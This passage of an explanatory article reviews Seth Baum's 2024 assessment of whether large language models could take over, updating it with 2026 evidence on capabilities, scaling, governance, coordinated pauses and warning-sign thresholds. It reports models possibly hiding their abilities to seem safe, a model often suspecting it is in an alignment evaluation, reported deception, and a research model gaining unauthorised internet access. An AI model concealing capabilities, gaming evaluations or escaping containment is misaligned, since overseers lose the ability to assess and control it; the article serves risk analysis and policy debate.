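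Anthropic has since reported that Claude saved a lot of labor on some jobs. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of software error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025, but later considered it about as good.

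Such examples can exaggerate the overall benefit. The Decoder notes that METR has found developers tend to overestimate how much AI raises their productivity. The fixes also had a clear goal and an obvious measure of success. Running an economy requires coordinating ongoing work, much of it physical, and fixing failures before they spread.

Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. This suggests that their employers value the agents highly, but it does not show that the agents bring in more money than they cost.

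In all these cases, people choose the jobs and control the money, so the cases are weak evidence about an AI that earns money to fund a takeover. They are more relevant to a gradual takeover, in which firms give work to AI because doing so is profitable and no model has to seek control.

### How likely was a takeover in 2024?

Baum concluded that PT, the probability that the models were able to take over, was low and perhaps very low. He found that they had some ability in all six areas, and so thought it "superficially reasonable" to worry. But they performed poorly at strategizing and fell significantly short on intelligence amplification, hacking and technology research. They showed substantial promise only in social manipulation and economic productivity.

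Models can now carry out cyber operations without step-by-step direction, which closes one of the gaps behind this verdict. The gaps in planning, research and economic work have narrowed. None of this evidence shows whether models can plan a takeover against determined human opposition, recruit people for it, or develop the technology to carry it out.

PT was low in 2024 largely because the models were poor at planning. That argument does not apply to the systems of late 2026. PT may still be low for them, but the argument for that now has to depend more on the abilities that remain untested and on whether people could detect and stop an attempt.

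Even for the models of 2024, Baum gave three reasons not to set PT at zero:

- The models might have abilities that nobody had found. Baum thought this unlikely because so many people had examined them.
- Researchers do not know exactly what a takeover requires. Baum doubted that one could succeed without significant strategizing, but nobody had studied the question exhaustively.
- The models might be hiding their abilities so that people would think them safe. This is difficult to rule out for any AI system.

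Public attention is now less reassuring about undiscovered abilities, because companies use some of their most capable models internally and keep much of the evidence private. Concealment is also a more practical concern than in 2024, when a model would have had to hide a huge difference between its real and apparent planning ability for it to matter. Measured abilities are now much higher, so a smaller hidden difference could matter, and models have become better at recognizing tests.

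## Future models, warning signs and governance

Baum analyzed future models separately because even good evidence that the models of 2024 could not take over is only weak evidence about their successors. A hand-drawn curve sums up the analysis by plotting the risk of takeover catastrophe against LLM size. The risk is low for models close to those of 2024 and rises as models grow. It may eventually level off, because at some point extra size may stop adding capability. Baum reasons that if models still can't take over at that point, they never will.

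Baum drew the curve by hand to emphasize how imprecise it is. Nobody knows its exact shape or where it would level off, and Baum suspects that nobody has expert-level understanding of either. The curve fits a rapid takeover better than a gradual one, because the danger in a gradual takeover grows with the amount of work people hand over, and firms can hand over more work even if the models don't get larger.

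### Data, computing power and algorithms

Baum attributed most of the recent progress to increases in training data, computing power and model size. Each had possible limits.

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use up high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, by 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Baum thought a shortage might keep models below the level needed for takeover. In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets would match the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A shortage may still come, but data limits did not prevent the large gains of 2026 in hacking and AI research.

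One reason is that models can help to make their own training material. CFG, a European think tank, describes how OpenAI's o1 used extra computation while answering to produce better outputs, which could inform the training of later models. In coding and mathematics, developers can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones, which makes progress less dependent on human text. Baum had warned that models trained on synthetic data might drift away from human language, making them less useful, or away from human values, making them more dangerous. Models have not become less useful, but a drift in values is harder to rule out, because an automatic check can confirm that code works but not that people would approve of how the model produced it.

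Spending on computing power had grown exponentially. If that trend continued, within years to a few decades it would reach the limit of what large corporations, or even large governments, could fund. Baum thought funders might give up sooner because LLMs were losing money, but they have not. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts revenue growth from frontier models at more than 400 percent in a year and projects that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. Spending on that scale also brings the funding limit closer, since it can't keep multiplying for long.

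Baum noted that better hardware and algorithms could raise capabilities even if spending stayed fixed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, two years of progress would be equivalent to 36 times more computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

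Some abilities had also appeared unexpectedly as models grew. Researchers disagreed about whether these jumps were real or resulted from how the models were scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time, independently of the others, scores about 0.1 percent, while one that gets each right 90 percent of the time scores about 35 percent. The score can therefore jump even if the underlying skill improves steadily. In Baum's view, such surprises make risk hard to predict under either explanation, and reports of unexpected deception were the most worrying for takeover.

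### Does deep learning have a ceiling?

LLMs rely on deep learning, a technique for finding and modeling patterns in complex data. AI researchers questioned by Cremer (2021) disagreed on whether deep learning could produce machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They disagreed mainly about whether it can handle all types of intelligence. Supporters of the "scaling hypothesis" expect larger deep learning systems to become highly advanced AI, while critics such as Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that this will take new methods.

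Baum leaned toward the critics and judged the continuing risk low because deep learning seemed to have fundamental limits. But he also advised against relying on any one expert's opinion, including his own. When knowledgeable people disagree this much, an analyst should give some weight to the possibility that scaling works, so the risk cannot be zero.

In the April 2025 commentary *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, Baum based this skepticism on the "bags of heuristics" theory, which holds that an LLM combines many narrow rules of thumb and has no general method or coherent model of the world. Such a system would do well in situations that resemble its training data but could fail badly elsewhere. A takeover would be an unfamiliar situation, with opponents who change their behavior.

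Some of the evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked inside LLMs doing simple sums. They found neurons that each responded to a numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and favored answers that matched it. Together these neurons usually produced the right answer without a general procedure for addition.

Other networks have learned more than rules of thumb. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a Claude model chose possible rhymes before it began writing a line of verse. GPT-4 seemed to lack this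 kind of planning when it tried to write reversible sentences.

These are narrow tasks, and an LLM could have some general methods while still relying mostly on heuristics. But the theory doesn't establish a limit on what LLMs can do, because a large enough collection of heuristics might be enough for a takeover. Agents already complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. The theory is a better reason to expect failures in unfamiliar situations than to expect progress to stop.

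### Is size still the right axis?

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means better prediction. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward desired behavior. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general capability index:

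| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025. It was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

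Size alone is therefore a poor guide to where a model sits on Baum's curve. A larger model may still be more capable when developers train it in the same way, but a better training method can raise the risk from a model of any size. This also weakens the argument about the plateau, because a new method could restart the rise even if larger models had stopped improving. A plateau would therefore not justify concluding "never". Measured capabilities would make a better axis than size, and Baum's advice on monitoring already relies on them.

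### Language models inside larger systems

Baum thought the most viable route to a takeover involving LLMs might be a system that combines them with other kinds of AI. The LLM could provide social manipulation and some of the economic productivity, while other components provided strategizing and intelligence amplification.

Baum's clearest example was Cicero, a system that Meta researchers built to play Diplomacy. In this board game, players negotiate in private, form alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero combined an LLM with a planning component that made up for the LLM's weakness at strategy. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the LLM then negotiated with people by writing messages that helped carry out the plan. According to Meta's 2022 paper, Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than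 one game in an online league.

Baum left open whether the LLM would be the main component of a dangerous system or a minor one. In today's agents it is usually the main one. The LLM now does the strategic planning itself and uses ordinary software to store information and to act, for example by browsing the web or running code.

This makes the distinction between an LLM and a system with LLM components much less useful. Testing the model without its tools can understate what it could do with them. But people can also limit an agent by restricting its tools and internet access, without changing the model.

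### No extreme measures, with one exception to watch for

Baum argued that governance of the LLMs of 2024 did not need to focus heavily on takeover and could concentrate on their other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly argued that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. For future models, Baum favored measures that would work reasonably well however the technology developed. For example, strong AI governance institutions in governments and companies would help with many AI problems even if takeover never became a danger.

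Yudkowsky proposed a much more drastic measure, a global moratorium on new LLMs, backed by military force if necessary, including a willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Baum objected that enforcing the moratorium could raise the risk of nuclear war, because China and the United States are both leading AI developers and nuclear powers. He found this tradeoff between risks hard to resolve in general, but thought such extreme measures might not be warranted for models that were nowhere near capable of takeover, or for slightly better ones.

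The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the size of the takeover risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a moratorium would remove this risk entirely but add a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, and that nuclear war would be one-tenth as bad as a takeover catastrophe. The added danger is then as bad as a 0.1 percent chance of takeover catastrophe. Leaving other drawbacks aside, the moratorium is worthwhile if the takeover risk is above 0.1 percent and harmful if it is below. A "low" risk could therefore justify a moratorium when a "very low" one would not.

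Some estimates are far above that level. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites tentative figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He put takeover risk at about 45 percent if safety efforts stay roughly as they are, with perhaps ten people at each company working to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7 percent with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. If these numbers were right, an agreement could be worth a substantial risk of conflict. But they are one person's judgments about an unprecedented event, and Baum warned that there may be no real experts on the probability of takeover.

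Unrestricted development could also lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. A fair assessment would compare the danger of enforcing a moratorium with the danger of an AI race without one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since proposed a less militarized version of his idea. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that countries agree to halt dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe AI applications. Baum's objection would apply to such an agreement to the extent that countries had to use force to uphold it.

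Baum advised against drastic action unless the evidence changed. He recommended monitoring AI systems for attempts to acquire power and for growth in the capabilities that takeover may require. Clear warning signs could justify halting further research and development until people had resolved the danger. They would have to act early, because governance might be impossible after a takeover.

Baum cites a scheme for the halt from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers are told to do the same. They resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place.

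### When should a warning sign trigger a halt?

The monitoring advice is hard to apply because Baum does not say what level of each capability takeover requires. Models have since become much better at planning and can now carry out cyber operations without step-by-step direction. By Baum's standard, these changes could justify stronger measures, but the article gives no way to tell whether they justify a halt.

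Others have tried to define the trigger more precisely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan, companies would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

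Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw problems with a limit on loss. According to oaoage's summary, the limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and companies could change a model's measured loss by adjusting how they train or test it. The limit might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

AI companies' safety frameworks go further than Baum's advice by linking named levels of capability to safeguards. But a company that writes its own thresholds also has a large say in deciding whether a model has crossed them. Crossing a threshold also does not necessarily lead to a halt. METR thought Anthropic's models might have passed an early warning threshold but still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

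Any threshold also requires reliable measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

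People outside the companies may not see the evidence at all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of AI research, human oversight of agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The research measure corresponds closely to Baum's C1, but none of the three would directly show whether a model could recruit people or plan against an opponent. Even with this access, evaluators may not be able to publish everything they learn. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's October assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern in an AI race.

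Legal duties to report incidents also have gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the scope of this duty is uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it reported a separate breach in Australia.

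According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The pause shows that a leading company can stop when something goes wrong. But the trigger was a containment failure, not a rise in capability, and an 11-day pause at one company is much easier to arrange than the coordinated halt that Alaga and Schuett described.

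In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period avoids one weakness of Baum's approach because it would not depend on anyone first finding a warning sign. It would still require agreement on what counts as "much stronger", and 90 days might not be enough to uncover a well-hidden problem. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it claims to regulate.

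### Baum's view since 2024

On his website, updated in July 2026, Baum still calls imminent takeover "unlikely" but adds that "there is some worrying uncertainty". An April 2026 commentary, *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*, describes mixed progress over the previous year and sets out a strategy for difficult political conditions in the United States. *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance*, from July, discusses recent cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response.

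Baum's view of how to govern AI has changed more. He now thinks that experts who give politically neutral advice directly to officials, as he did for much of his career, cut ordinary citizens out of policymaking and leave nobody with the political strength to push back against officials' bad decisions. He wants experts to help citizens organize, and he approves of public opposition to data centers, which he says is already shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business models. The 2024 article said little about who would make a company or government act on a warning sign. An organized public might do so, but only when companies disclose the warning signs.

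Experts remain divided. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that AI progress has strict "speed limits" and that policymakers can give "speculative" risks low priority. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose work was one of Baum's sources for the gradual scenario, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".
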